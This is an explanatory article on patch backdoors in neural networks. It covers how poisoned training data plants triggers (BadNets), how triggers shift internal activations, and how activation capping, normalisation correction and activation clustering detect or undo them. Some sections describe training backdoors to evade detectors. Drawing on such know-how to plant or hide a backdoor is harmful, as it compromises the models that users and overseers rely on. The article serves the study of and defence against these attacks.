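# Patch backdoors in neural networks: the activations they disturb and whether verification catches them

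## What a patch backdoor is and what verification checks

A patch backdoor is a hidden behaviour that an attacker trains into a neural network. The network handles ordinary inputs as its users expect, but it gives an output the attacker chose when the input contains a small fixed pattern, called a patch trigger, such as a sticker or a few bright pixels. A standard example is a road-sign recogniser that reads stop signs correctly until someone puts a yellow sticky note on one, which it then reads as a speed limit. Research on these backdoors dates from 2017, and many papers call them trojans. They concern anyone who uses a model that somebody else trained, or who trains on data that somebody else collected. The usual test of a model's quality is its accuracy on examples held back from training, which gives almost no information about how the model behaves when the trigger is present.

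### From pixels to a label

An image classifier receives an image as a list of numbers, one for each pixel of a greyscale picture or three for each pixel of a colour one, and returns a score for every class it can name. The work in between happens in layers. Each layer takes the numbers from the layer before, forms weighted sums of them, adds a constant to each sum and passes the results through a simple non-linear function φ:

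a_i = φ(w_i a_{i−1} + b_i)

Here a_0 is the image, w_i holds the weights of layer i, and b_i holds its constants, called biases. A common choice of φ replaces every negative number with zero. A neuron's activation is the number it outputs, and a_i is the vector of all the activations in layer i. The last hidden layer is called the penultimate layer. One more weighted sum turns its activations into class scores, the softmax function rescales these into probabilities, and the class with the highest probability becomes the label.

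*BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017), the study that introduced the attack, used a small digit recogniser that takes images of 28 by 28 pixels, or 784 numbers. Its two convolutional layers pass small grids of weights, called filters, over their input, and each filter produces a high activation wherever the input matches it. A penultimate layer of 512 neurons follows, and then an output layer that produces ten scores, one per digit. The output layer receives only the 512 penultimate activations, so a trigger that changes the label must also change those activations. Many attempts to detect backdoors from inside the network start from this fact.

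Training adjusts the weights and biases until the network's outputs match the training labels as closely as possible. Any weights that reproduce the labels meet this goal, including weights that make the outputs depend on a sticker.

### The trigger and the poisoned data

Write x for a clean image, t for the attacker's pattern and m for a mask of the same size as the image, with the value 1 where the patch goes and 0 everywhere else. The triggered image is then

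x' = (1 − m)⊙x + m⊙t

where ⊙ means multiplication pixel by pixel. Outside the patch the original pixels survive; inside it the pattern replaces them. For a trigger of one bright pixel in a digit image, m has a single 1 and 783 zeros. The same m and t serve for every image, which makes the attack cheap to use: one sticker design works on any stop sign.

The attacker usually plants the backdoor by poisoning the training data. He takes some training images, applies the formula to them, changes their labels to the target class (the output he wants) and puts them in the training set. The network then learns the original task and the rule about the patch together. Experimenters measure the result by clean accuracy, the share of ordinary images that the backdoored model classifies correctly, and by attack success rate (ASR), the share of triggered images classified as the target class. If ASR is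 computed on a whole test set, even a ten-class model with no backdoor scores about 10%, because a tenth of the images already belong to the target class. Careful experimenters therefore leave those images out.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a taxonomy of attacks, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025). The taxonomy defines backdoor poisoning as a poisoning attack that makes a model perform a behaviour the attacker selected whenever an input follows a particular "backdoor pattern". Its example is a square of white pixels, but the pattern can be any transformation of the input or insertion into it, so the definition covers more than patches.

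Other kinds of trigger can be understood as departures from the formula. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) surveys the main ones. A blended trigger gives m a small fractional value over a wide area, so the pattern shows only faintly. A warped trigger bends the image slightly, moving pixels without pasting anything in, and no mask describes it. With an input-specific trigger, a second network computes a new pattern for each image, so there is no single t for a defender to find. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the final report of the US intelligence research programme TrojAI, describes patch variants in which a coloured polygon works only on images of one source class, only at one position, or only in one colour.

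### The BadNets experiments

Gu and colleagues started from the fact that training a large network can take weeks on many processors, so users often pay someone else to do it or download a finished model. Both practices give an attacker a chance to insert a backdoor.

In the outsourced-training setting, the user chooses the architecture (the number, size and type of layers) and sends it to a trainer, who returns the weights. Because she does not fully trust the trainer, she keeps back a validation set and accepts the model only if its accuracy on that set reaches a threshold a*. She may take this threshold from experience, from a simpler model she has trained herself or from a service contract. A malicious trainer may add and relabel training images, alter the training settings or write the weights by hand, but he never sees the validation set and cannot change the architecture. The fixed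 architecture rules out the obvious construction, in which a second network detects the trigger and overrides the first, so he has to fit both the normal task and the backdoor into the weights of a network designed only for the normal task.

The digit experiments showed that a network can learn a backdoor with little or no loss of accuracy on clean images. The baseline network, trained without poisoned images, reached 99.5% accuracy. Gu and colleagues tested two triggers, a single bright pixel and a small pattern of bright pixels, both in the bottom right corner of the image, which they had checked is always dark in clean images. With the single pixel, they ran all 90 attacks that turn one digit into another. Clean error rose by at most 0.17 percentage points over the baseline, and in some cases it fell. The backdoor failed on at most 0.09% of triggered images. In a harder version, the trigger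 had to change every digit to the next one up. The average clean error was 0.48%, against 0.50% for the baseline, and the attack failed on 0.56% of triggered images. The attack worked when poisoned images made up 10% of the training set. A larger share made the trigger more reliable but slightly reduced clean accuracy.

In one attack, researchers trained a road-sign detector on 8,612 American traffic images in three classes (stop, speed limit and warning) and pasted a trigger the size of a sticky note onto the signs. The trigger was meant to make the detector classify stop signs as speed limit signs.

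| Model | Average clean accuracy | Triggered stop signs read as speed limits |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | 90.0% | – |
| Yellow square | 89.3% | 90.3% |
| Picture of a bomb | 87.1% | 94.2% |
| Picture of a flower | 90.2% | 93.7% |

They also stuck a real yellow note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it. The backdoored model labelled it a speed limit sign with 95% confidence. One photograph is weak evidence that the backdoor would work reliably on the road, but it shows that a pattern pasted digitally during training can carry over to a physical object.

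The second setting is transfer learning, in which a user downloads a trained model and retrains part of it for a new task. Here the user took an American traffic sign model with a backdoor that caused random errors, kept its convolutional layers and retrained the rest on clean Swedish signs. The backdoor survived in weakened form. Accuracy was 74.9% on clean signs and 61.6% on signs with the trigger, compared with 72.7% and 70.2% for a model without a backdoor that was retrained the same way. The 25% drop reported in the paper's abstract comes from a stronger version of the attack, in which the attacker multiplied by 20 the weights leading into the neurons that respond to the trigger. This lowered accuracy on triggered signs to 45.1%, but it also lowered accuracy on clean signs to 68.3%, which a user could have noticed by comparing the model with one that had no backdoor.

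### Why a held-out test does not find it

The acceptance rule measures an average over the validation set. If no image in that set carries the trigger, the average does not include the model's behaviour on triggered images, so a backdoored model and a clean one can get the same score. Adding more clean images does not help, because it only gives a more precise estimate of clean accuracy, which the attacker deliberately preserved. In the digit experiments, the validation set had essentially no chance of containing the trigger by accident, because the corner where the trigger appears is dark in every clean image.

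Cruder forms of poisoning do fail this test. Vassilev and colleagues note that attacks that degrade a model across the board usually show up in standard performance metrics. A backdoored model can also fail if the backdoor lowers its accuracy on ordinary inputs. With a* set at 88%, the user in the road-sign experiment would have rejected the bomb model, whose accuracy on ordinary speed-limit signs was 76.3% compared with 88.3% for the clean model, but she would have accepted the other two. She would have learned from the rejection only that the model's accuracy was too low, not that it had a backdoor.

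A tester who guesses patches blindly has almost no chance of finding the trigger in images of any realistic size. In a digit image, a patch of 3 by 3 pixels that are each black or white has 512 possible patterns and 676 possible positions, or about 346,000 combinations. With 256 shades of grey per pixel, there are more than 10²¹ patterns alone. The tester doesn't need an exact match, as the real sticky note showed, but a useful search still needs some information from the model itself.

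### Where a check can be made

Verification can mean formal verification, which Vassilev and colleagues define as mathematically rigorous methods that certify a property of a network, such as its robustness to small changes in the input. More broadly, it can mean all the checks someone makes on data, model and behaviour before accepting a model for use. The NIST taxonomy includes these broader checks under other names: validation and testing before deployment, sanitisation of the training data, and model inspection, which analyses a trained model before deployment to determine whether it was poisoned.

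Defenders can look for a backdoor in the training data, in the finished model or in the inputs the model receives in use. These approaches have quite different requirements.

| Place of the check | When | What the defender needs |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Before release | The data actually used, with labels; for methods that read activations, also a model trained on it |
| Finished model, weights open | Before release | The weights; often a small set of clean samples, sometimes a collection of reference models |
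| Finished model, queries only | Before release | Permission to send inputs and read back labels or confidences |
| Incoming inputs | After release | The live inputs and the model's response to them; for some methods, its activations |

Checking the training data, the first row, doesn't help a buyer in the outsourced setting of Gu and colleagues. There, the user supplied the training set and the poisoned images existed only in the trainer's copy, so she would find none in her own. The check makes sense for a developer who trains in-house on images gathered from outside.

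Reese and colleagues explain that organisations often acquire models from vendors or open repositories with limited or no view of the training data, so the TrojAI programme asked for tools to detect, before deployment, whether a finished model contains a trojan. To test these tools, its evaluators built 19,264 models for images, text and other tasks, roughly half of them with trojans. A defender who has the weights can read every activation and calculate how each pixel influences each score, while a customer of a hosted service can only submit inputs and see the outputs.

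One provenance check compares a file's cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint of its contents, with the hash the uploader published. A match shows that the download is the file the uploader posted, but not what the uploader did during training. In 2017, users did not reliably make even this check. Gu and colleagues found 22 entries with no hash in the Caffe Model Zoo, then a leading repository, and one popular model whose hash did not match its file. None of the 24 comments under that model mentioned the mismatch, which the researchers attributed to the model's author forgetting to update the entry.

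Checks on incoming inputs come too late to count as verification before release, but they have an advantage over the earlier checks because the attacker has to show the trigger to use the backdoor. They are also the only one of the three kinds of check that can catch a backdoor that was inactive during inspection. Abbasi and colleagues describe attacks that deliver a benign-looking model and switch on its backdoor later by flipping a single bit while the model is deployed. Checking inputs delays each query and raises some false alarms on harmless ones.

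One difficulty in inspecting a finished model is that a patch can fool even a model that nobody has tampered with. For example, an attacker can compute a sticker, called an adversarial patch, that causes such a model to misread a stop sign. The patch exploits weaknesses left by ordinary training, and its appearance depends largely on the model. To create a backdoor, the attacker first chooses a pattern, which can be as inconspicuous as he likes, and then trains the model to respond to it. He therefore needs influence over the training as well as the input.

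The distinction is much less clear without the model's history. Reese and colleagues say the two behave very similarly, so a detector that finds a patch that reliably flips the label may have found either. Their evaluators tried to widen the gap by making the test models accurate and reasonably robust to adversarial inputs, but the confusion still affected the programme throughout. Clean models can also learn shortcuts from their training data that work much like a planted trigger. These natural backdoors add to the false alarms.

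## How a patch changes the activations inside a network

Planted and natural backdoors both arise because training puts weight on any feature that predicts the label, even one unrelated to the object in the picture. Reese and colleagues give the example of a model that always associates cows with grassy backgrounds. An attacker who poisons a training set adds such a feature deliberately. The patch has the same pixels in every poisoned image and, in the simplest attack, always comes with the same label, so few other features predict a label as reliably with as little computation.

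### How training builds the shortcut

Each training step adjusts every weight slightly to lower the loss, a measure of error. For a classifier, the loss on one image is usually −log p, where p is the probability the network assigns to the image's label.

The effect is easiest to follow in the output layer. Leaving out the biases, the score of class c is

s_c = u_c · a

where a is the vector of penultimate activations and u_c holds the weights that lead from them to class c. For an image labelled with the target class T, one training step adds η(1 − p_T)a to u_T and subtracts ηp_c a from the weights of each other class c. Here p_c is the probability the network currently gives to class c, and η sets the size of the step.

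Suppose the attacker pastes the patch on pictures of a dog, a ship and a frog and labels all three T. Each picture activates some neurons through its own content and others, at first only slightly, through the patch. Training on each picture raises the weights from the patch-sensitive neurons to T. It also raises the weights from the dog, ship or frog neurons to T, but the far more numerous clean pictures of dogs, ships and frogs lower those weights again, because T is the wrong label for them. The clean pictures don't lower the weights from the patch-sensitive neurons, because none of them contains the patch.

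Raising a neuron's activation on a poisoned image lowers the loss whenever the neuron's weight towards the target class T exceeds its average weight over all classes, with each class counted in proportion to its current probability. Training therefore also adjusts the weights in earlier layers so that such a neuron responds more strongly to the patch. The stronger response leads to larger updates to the output weights, and larger output weights lead to larger updates in the earlier layers. This process slows down only as p_T, the probability of T on poisoned images, approaches 1, because the gradient contains the factor (1 − p_T).

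A network needs few examples to learn the pattern because it never varies. *Backdoor Mitigation by Correcting the Distribution of Neural Activations* (Li, Xiang and colleagues, 2023) planted backdoors in networks trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes, by putting a 3-by-3-pixel patch on 900 of the 50,000 training images. The models averaged 91.2% accuracy on clean images and an attack success rate (ASR) of 95.7%.

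### From filters to backdoor neurons

An early convolutional filter can detect a small patch almost by itself. For example, a hypothetical patch could be a 3 by 3 chequerboard with five white pixels (value 1) and four black ones (value 0). A filter that detects it could have weights of +1 at the white positions and −1 at the black positions, with a bias of −4. On the patch, the sum is 5 − 4 = 1, and the neuron outputs 1. The sum is 5 − 4 − 4 = −3 on a plain white area and −4 on a plain black one, and the non-linear function turns both into zero. One wrong pixel in the patch also reduces the output to zero. With a bias of −3, the filter would still respond with one wrong pixel but not with two.

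When Gu and colleagues plotted the first-layer filters of their backdoored digit recognisers, some filters appeared to serve only to recognise the trigger. They found no such filters in the road-sign networks. They believe this is partly because the signs and the trigger stickers on them appear in the photographs at many sizes and angles, so a single small grid of weights cannot match them all. They suggest that these networks build a detector for the sticker over several layers, much as networks combine edges and patches of colour into the shapes of ordinary objects.

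In the last convolutional layer of a road-sign network, the trigger did have dedicated neurons. Gu and colleagues took the difference between the layer's average activations on clean signs and on triggered signs. Three groups of neurons were active only when the sticker was present, and the other neurons showed no effect. A backdoor neuron is one whose activation changes strongly when the trigger appears and which drives the attacker's chosen output.

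A difference in averages does not prove that these neurons cause the wrong label. The strengthened transfer-learning attack is better evidence, because it multiplied the weights leading into these three groups. Multiplying them by 100, the highest factor the researchers tried, halved accuracy on triggered Swedish signs, to 30.8%. It also cut accuracy on clean signs to 59.4%, which suggests that these neurons affected clean signs too. Either they were slightly active on clean signs, or they were so close to their threshold that the larger weights switched them on. Since this backdoor causes random errors, its neurons moved the network away from the correct class but not toward a particular wrong one.

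### A worked example

In this example with invented numbers, a network has three classes, A, B and T, and four neurons in its penultimate layer. Neuron 1 responds mostly to features of class A, neuron 2 to features of B and neuron 3 to features of T, while neuron 4 is a backdoor neuron. A clean image of class A produces the activations (3, 0.5, 0.4, 0.1). The patch changes only the activation of neuron 4, which rises from 0.1 to 4.

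| Class | Output weights | Score, clean image | Score, with patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1.5, 0.2, 0, −0.5) | 4.55 | 2.6 |
| B | (0.1, 1.4, 0, −0.5) | 0.95 | −1.0 |
| T | (0, 0.1, 1.2, 2) | 0.73 | 8.53 |

The score of T on the clean image is 0.1 × 0.5 + 1.2 × 0.4 + 2 × 0.1 = 0.73. The patch raises the last term to 2 × 4 = 8 and the total to 8.53. Softmax converts the clean scores into a probability of about 95% for A and the triggered scores into more than 99% for T. The label changes to T once neuron 4's activation exceeds 1.63, so the attack would still work if a partly hidden or badly lit sticker produced only half the response, an activation of 2.

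If neuron 4 has a mean of 0.1 and a standard deviation of 0.1 on clean inputs, the patch has moved it (4 − 0.1) / 0.1 = 39 standard deviations from its mean, far outside ordinary variation. Neuron 1 is still at 3, so the evidence that the picture shows an A reaches the penultimate layer intact and is outweighed only at the output layer.

For every image, the patch lowers the scores of A and B by 1.95 and raises the score of T by 7.8. A fixed change like this can send all inputs to one class, but it can't implement the harder digit attack of Gu and colleagues, in which every digit becomes the next one up and 9 becomes 0. A fixed change would have to raise the score of 1 relative to 0, of 2 relative to 1, and so on round to 0 relative to 9. These ten differences add up to zero, so they can't all be positive. In a network with this backdoor, the patch has to interact with the content of the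 image before the output layer, and the change in the activations depends on the digit. The trigger filters in the digit recognisers came from networks of this type, so a specialised detector in the first layer doesn't imply an equally simple effect in the last.

### Measurements across many attacks

Cheng, Shen and colleagues (2024) make the most extensive comparison in *UNIT*. They trained one clean model and a set of models carrying eleven different backdoors on CIFAR-10, all using ResNet-18, a common image classifier with 18 layers. In the twelfth layer of each model, they selected the 1% of neurons that contributed most to the output on triggered inputs, as measured by SHAP, which assigns each neuron a share of the result. They then recorded these neurons' activations on 1,000 clean and 1,000 triggered inputs and reduced them to fewer dimensions for plotting. In the backdoored models,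 the two sets of inputs lay far apart, and the triggered inputs produced much higher activations.

The selection could have produced part of this gap, since neurons that contribute a lot on triggered images are likely to be highly active on them. As a control, Cheng and colleagues pasted the BadNets patch onto the clean model's inputs and picked neurons by the same procedure. The two distributions were indistinguishable, so neither selection alone nor the mere presence of an odd patch explains the gap. Most of the eleven attacks use something other than a fixed patch, such as image filters, reflections, warping or patterns that a second network computes for each image, so strong activation of a few neurons is not specific to patches.

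Cheng and colleagues then tested whether the high activations matter. They set an upper limit for each neuron, starting at its mean on clean inputs plus four standard deviations, and lowered the limits as long as accuracy on a small clean set stayed within two percentage points of the original. They then reduced any activation above its limit to the limit. For the BadNets patch, ASR fell from 100% to 0.8% and clean accuracy from 94.8% to 92.5%. Across fourteen attacks, average ASR fell from 98.4% to 3.2%. Capping the activations disables most of these backdoors, so they depend on the excess activation.

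The gap can be smaller than 39 standard deviations. One of the attacks gives the whole image a sunlit look and includes extra training to stop the network from relying on simple features. Against this attack, Cheng and colleagues tried the same activation limit for every neuron. With the limit at 3.5 standard deviations above the mean, 20% of triggered images were still assigned to the target class. Lowering it to 1.5 standard deviations cut this to 4%, but clean accuracy fell to 40%. Some of the activations that carried this backdoor evidently fell within the range that ordinary images produce. Adjusting the limit for each neuron gave the same 4% with 91.6% clean accuracy, which suggests that the overlap varies greatly between neurons.

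Cheng and colleagues also describe hybrid neurons, which contribute to both the ordinary task and the backdoor. Pruning (deleting) such a neuron reduces accuracy on clean inputs, but keeping it preserves the backdoor. The worked example, in which one neuron handles the trigger and three handle everything else, is therefore an extreme case.

### Reversing the shift

Li and colleagues compared the activations for the same images with and without the trigger. They describe the effect as a shift of the whole distribution, because the trigger pushes the activations of different images in a similar direction. In their example, a single neuron in the penultimate layer of a ResNet-18, the distributions for clean and triggered images diverge in the backdoored model but almost coincide in a clean model given the same trigger.

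A single neuron is weak evidence about a whole network, but the researchers also tested what happens when the shift is reversed. Measuring the shift requires images that contain the trigger, which a defender wouldn't know. They therefore estimated the trigger using trigger inversion, a search for an input pattern that makes the model behave as if its trigger were present. The network's normalisation layers subtract a stored mean from each neuron's input and divide by a stored standard deviation. The researchers changed these stored values until the activations of triggered images had nearly the same distribution as those of clean images. This altered fewer than 10,000 numbers and left about 11 million trained weights unchanged.

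The table gives the results for patch triggers ranging from 3 by 3 pixels on the smallest images to 21 by 21 on the largest. The last two columns give the share of triggered images that the model assigned to their true class.

| Dataset | Clean accuracy of backdoored model | ASR before correction | True class before | True class after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (10 classes) | 91.2% | 95.7% | 4.0% | 88.4% |
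| German road signs (43 classes) | 95.2% | 100% | 0% | 93.1% |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | 68.0% | 90.4% | 7.8% | 65.3% |
| TinyImageNet (200 classes) | 51.9% | 80.6% | 11.3% | 49.7% |
| ImageNette (10 classes) | 86.3% | 91.4% | 7.7% | 79.4% |
| Faces (18 people) | 89.9% | 97.7% | 2.2% | 88.9% |

Clean accuracy is a reasonable ceiling for the last column, because a model that misclassifies a third of clean images will misclassify a similar share of corrected ones. The correction comes close to that ceiling except on ImageNette, where it falls about seven points short. This is stronger evidence than a plot, because it shows that the network still holds information about the true class when the patch is present, as neuron 1 did in the example, and that the displaced activations cause the wrong label. The correction worked equally well when the trigger moved each CIFAR-10 class to the next,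 raising the share of images classified correctly from 4.3% to 88.4%.

The correction works less well on triggers that cover the whole picture. With a faint wave pattern across the image, it cut ASR from 99.9% to 1.6%, but only 34% of the triggered images went back to their true class. This is probably because a small patch hides less than 1% of a CIFAR-10 image, whereas the wave disturbs every part of it, including the parts the network needs to recognise the object.

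Li and colleagues also prove a version of the result for a simplified case. Inputs come from two classes with Gaussian (bell-shaped) distributions centred on −μ and +μ, and the network has one hidden layer with linear activations. The trigger moves the mean of the source class from −μ to −μ + ε. This adds w_j · ε on average to the weighted sum of hidden neuron j, where w_j is the vector of that neuron's weights. If the trigger leaves the spread of the inputs unchanged, subtracting w_j · ε restores the clean distribution exactly. Let α measure how much of the shift remains, from 0 (fully corrected) to 1 (uncorrected). They prove that the probability of a triggered input receiving its true class falls steadily as α rises, assuming that the classifier labels more than half the inputs of each class correctly, that the attack succeeds more than half the time, and that triggered inputs vary no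 more than clean ones. At α = 0 the probability equals the clean accuracy on the source class.

A network with linear activations can only separate two classes with a flat boundary, so the proof does not extend to the networks in the table. It does explain why a partial correction should help in proportion to its size, and the experiments on real networks are consistent with this.

### The hyperplane claim

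A shift describes where triggered inputs move. Wang, Mei and colleagues, in *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers*, make a bolder claim about where they end up. A trigger has to work whatever else is in the picture, so, they argue, the activations that represent it should be independent of those that represent the content. They write the region of triggered inputs as

H = {a : m⊙a = m⊙t}

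where m and t now refer to neurons instead of pixels: m picks out the backdoor neurons, and t gives the values they take when the trigger is present. All other neurons are free. In the worked example m is (0, 0, 0, 1) and t is (0, 0, 0, 4), so H contains every activation vector whose last entry is 4. This is a hyperplane, the equivalent in higher dimensions of a flat sheet in ordinary space. If m picks out several neurons, H is a flat region of fewer dimensions.

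Wang and colleagues planted six kinds of backdoor in ResNet-18 models trained on CIFAR-10 and plotted the activations of the last convolutional layer in three dimensions. Two axes showed the main directions in which clean images vary. The vertical axis showed the norm (overall size) of the activations in the 3% of neurons most important to the backdoor. Most triggered inputs had nearly the same norm, so they formed a flat layer in the plot, unlike the clean inputs.

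The plot fits the claim but tests only part of it. Two sets of activations can have the same overall size and differ in every neuron, as (3, 4) and (5, 0) do, so a constant height doesn't establish that each backdoor neuron takes a constant value. The researchers also used triggered inputs to help choose the vertical axis, which makes a clear pattern more likely. The detector they built on the idea provides better support. It averaged 86.5% accuracy across four attacks using activations from the ninth convolutional layer and 94.75% using those from the last, as would be expected if trigger and content become easier to separate as they pass through the network.

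### Whether every backdoor must leave this trace

Some change in the penultimate layer is unavoidable, and the worked example shows how much. To move the label from A to T, the patch must close the gap between their scores, s_A − s_T = 3.82. A change Δa in the activations alters that gap by (u_T − u_A) · Δa, which cannot exceed the product of the two vectors' lengths. The change must therefore satisfy

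‖Δa‖ ≥ (s_A − s_T) / ‖u_T − u_A‖ = 3.82 / 3.15 ≈ 1.21

The patch in the example moves the activations by 3.9, more than three times the minimum. But the inequality applies to anything that changes the label, including replacing the picture with a genuine picture of class T. It therefore guarantees that the activations move, but not that they move somewhere unusual.

Suppose ordinary images of T produce activations near (0.2, 0.3, 4, 0.1), for which T scores 5.03 and the other classes less than 0.4. A network could in principle send a triggered image of A to exactly that point. Every neuron in the penultimate layer would then be within its normal range, and the layer's activations would look like those for an ordinary image of T. Any trace would have to be in earlier layers, where the patch and the features of A enter separately. None of the measurements rules this out. They cover attacks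 that mostly weren't designed to avoid leaving a trace, and many come from one small architecture and one dataset of tiny photographs.

Cheng and colleagues tried to train backdoored networks so that the trigger changes their activations less. They added a penalty to the training loss equal to the squared difference between the activations of each clean image and its triggered copy, summed over all layers. With the heaviest penalty, the measured difference fell about 74-fold, from 0.1108 to 0.0015. The backdoor still worked on 100% of triggered images, and clean accuracy dropped by only 1.4 points. A fixed threshold on the size of the difference would therefore be an unreliable test for backdoors.

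Capping each activation at its own limit nevertheless disabled this backdoor, reducing ASR to 0.9%. Rescaling may explain this. Dividing neuron 4's incoming weights and bias by ten and multiplying its outgoing weights by ten leaves the network's scores unchanged but shrinks the jump caused by the patch from 3.9 to 0.39. The neuron's standard deviation on clean inputs also shrinks, from 0.1 to 0.01, so the jump is still 39 standard deviations. Training under the penalty may have had a similar effect, making the difference small in absolute terms but not relative to the neuron's normal range.

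Wang and colleagues argue that a successful backdoor must separate trigger and content in the last convolutional layer, because a network that mixes the two will lose either clean accuracy or attack success. They then built an attack against their own detector, with a penalty that pushes the trigger's features away from independence. The detector's accuracy fell from 98% to 65%, where guessing on an even mix of clean and backdoored models would score 50%. The penalty also reduced clean accuracy from 94.3% to 87.4% and the attack success rate from almost 100% to 93.7%.

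The result supports a trade-off between evasion and accuracy more than it supports the claim that a backdoor needs the structure the detector usually relied on. The attack at least weakened that structure, and the backdoor still worked on 93.7% of triggered images, which is a success in practice. The seven-point loss in clean accuracy would alert a buyer who knows what accuracy to expect, but it might go unnoticed by a buyer with nothing to compare against. One attempt at evasion gives only an upper bound on the performance an attacker must give up, since a better-designed penalty could reduce the loss.

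### Why the trace is absent without the trigger

An activation depends on both the weights and the input. Li and colleagues measured the shift between a(x), the activations for an image without the trigger, and a(x'), the activations for the same image with it. A defender with a finished model and a folder of clean images can compute a(x), but she needs the patch to compute a(x'). In the worked example, she would find from ten thousand clean images that neuron 4 has a mean of 0.1 and rarely exceeds 0.4. Networks contain many quiet neurons, some of which respond to rare but legitimate features, so a low average is no sign of tampering. Because Cheng and colleagues cannot tell which neurons belong to a backdoor, their method places a limit on all of them, which lowers accuracy on clean models by 0.3 to 2.8 points for no benefit.

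A backdoor's trace can be very easy to find when triggered examples are available. Reese and colleagues report an experiment on language models with a phrase as the trigger. For each layer, the evaluators averaged the activations over inputs that set off the backdoor and over inputs that did not, and used the difference between the two averages as a direction. They then scored new inputs by how far their activations lay along that direction. In the median case, at the best layer, an input that set off the backdoor scored higher than one that didn't 99.3% of the time. Such a simple test is possible only because the evaluators knew the trigger and could produce as many examples as they needed.

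They had no such success with sparse autoencoders, which learn without labelled examples. A sparse autoencoder rewrites a network's activations as a large set of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Ideally, each feature corresponds to a recognisable concept. The evaluators trained autoencoders on one clean and one backdoored language model and looked for features that the trigger switched on. The two models differed no more on triggered text than on harmless text. With only two models this is a weak negative result, but it suggests that a general inventory of a network's features can miss a trace that is obvious to someone who knows the trigger.

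Testing patterns that resemble the trigger may not reveal the backdoor either. An attacker can train away the tolerance that let a real sticky note work in place of the pasted one. Cheng and colleagues used a picture of a yellow flower as the trigger and, alongside the poisoned images, included images with a slightly noisy flower and the correct label. The noisy flower's success rate fell from 100% to 6.8% at a noise level of 0.05 and to 0.6% at 0.1, while the exact flower still worked every time. In another experiment, they restricted the backdoor to one source class. The patch then succeeded on about 98% of images from that class and roughly 3% of images from the others, so a tester who had guessed the right patch would see almost no effect if she tried it only on other classes.

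The neuron's response also makes the patch harder to find with a gradient-based search. The chequerboard filter outputs exactly zero on most image regions, and slightly changing any single pixel leaves the output at zero. The neuron therefore provides no gradient for the search to follow until the input already resembles the patch. Real backdoor neurons often activate slightly on ordinary inputs, which provides some gradient, though how much depends on the attacker's training.

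The weights, by contrast, are in the model file whether or not anyone shows the network a sticker. In the example, the output weight from neuron 4 to class T is 2, which is larger than the other weights in that small table. But a real network has millions of weights, and a large one may equally belong to a legitimate feature. A developer who has the poisoned training set can detect the backdoor more easily than someone with only the finished model, because the attacker had to put triggered images in the set, and running them through the network produces activations that clean images never produce.

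## Finding poisoned training examples by their activations

A developer who trains in-house can run every training image through the trained network, record its penultimate-layer activations, and examine the results one label at a time, because activations differ far more between classes than within one. If an attacker has relabelled patched pictures as class T, the images labelled T consist of two groups, genuine pictures of T and patched pictures of something else.

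In the earlier worked example, genuine images of T had activations near (0.2, 0.3, 4, 0.1), while a patched image of class A had (3, 0.5, 0.4, 4). The two points are about 6 apart, in a network where neuron 4 ordinarily varies by about 0.1. Researchers use the term latent separability when triggered and clean inputs given the same label form distinct groups in activation space. All the filters in this section depend on this property to some degree.

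### Splitting each label in two

*Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (Chen, Carvalho and colleagues, 2018) turned the idea into a procedure that needs no trusted data. The defender first trains a network on the suspect data, including the poison, so that the backdoor forms. Only a network that has learned the patch responds strongly to it. She then records the last hidden layer's activations for every training image and groups them by class.

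Next she reduces each activation vector to ten numbers, because in hundreds of dimensions the distances between points become nearly equal and grouping by distance works poorly. Chen and colleagues used independent component analysis to look for a few directions along which the data vary independently. Six or fourteen components worked about as well as ten.

The defender then divides each class into two clusters with k-means. This algorithm starts with two initial centres, assigns every point to the nearer one, moves each centre to the mean of its points and repeats until the assignments stop changing. It returns two clusters even for a class with no poison in it, so the defender still has to decide whether the split indicates poisoning. Chen and colleagues proposed three tests for this.

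One test compares the sizes of the clusters. A clean class tends to split roughly in half, whereas a class with 15% poison splits into 15% and 85%. Another test uses the silhouette score, which measures how well two clusters fit the data. For each point, let d₁ be its mean distance to the other points in its own cluster and d₂ its mean distance to the points in the other cluster. Its silhouette is (d₂ − d₁) / max(d₁, d₂), and the class's score is the average over all its points. Two tight, distant groups score close to 1, and a single group cut in half scores close to 0.

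In the remaining test, exclusionary reclassification, the defender removes a suspicious cluster, trains a second model on the rest of the data and uses it to classify the removed images. If the images are genuine, most of them should receive their training label. If they are patched 3s labelled as 4s, the second model should classify them as 3s because it has never learned the patch. The defender divides the number of images that receive their training label by the number that receive the most common other label, and treats a ratio below 1 as a sign of poison.

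Chen and colleagues applied all three tests to ten classes, each in a poisoned and a clean version.

| Test | Poisoned versions | Clean versions |
|---|---|---|
| Share of images in the smaller cluster | 9–29% | 30–47% |
| Silhouette score | 0.09–0.33 | 0.07–0.11 |
| Reclassification ratio | 0–0.13 | 3.5–315 |

Only the reclassification ratio separates the poisoned and clean versions of the classes by a wide margin. The size test barely separates them, and it requires the defender to guess in advance how much poison an attacker could have inserted. The silhouette ranges overlap, so a threshold of 0.12 would raise no false alarms on these classes but would miss two of the ten poisoned ones, a digit class that scored 0.10 and a class of warning signs that scored 0.09 with or without poison.

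The clusters separated poisoned examples from clean ones nearly perfectly. The experiments covered handwritten digits, American road signs in five classes and film reviews from Rotten Tomatoes, where the trigger was a made-up signature at the end of a positive review labelled as negative. With 10% poison in every digit class, the clusters sorted 99.97% of images correctly. The F1 score, which combines the share of flagged images that are poisoned with the share of poisoned images that are flagged, was 99.96%. Results at 15% and 33% were nearly identical. Every example fell into the right cluster for the road signs at 15% and 33% poison and for the reviews at 10%. Clustering the raw pixels of the digits at 10% poison gave an F1 score of only 15.8%, so the separation comes from what the network has learned and is largely absent from the images.

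Clustering can separate poisoned images from clean ones even when the class has natural subgroups. Chen and colleagues merged the digits 7, 8 and 9 into one class and poisoned it with patched 4s, 5s and 6s, and the clusters sorted 99.9% of the images correctly. They argue that the network never had to tell a 7 from an 8 during training, because both had the same label, but it did have to distinguish both from a 4, and a patched 4 still activates many of the features of a 4.

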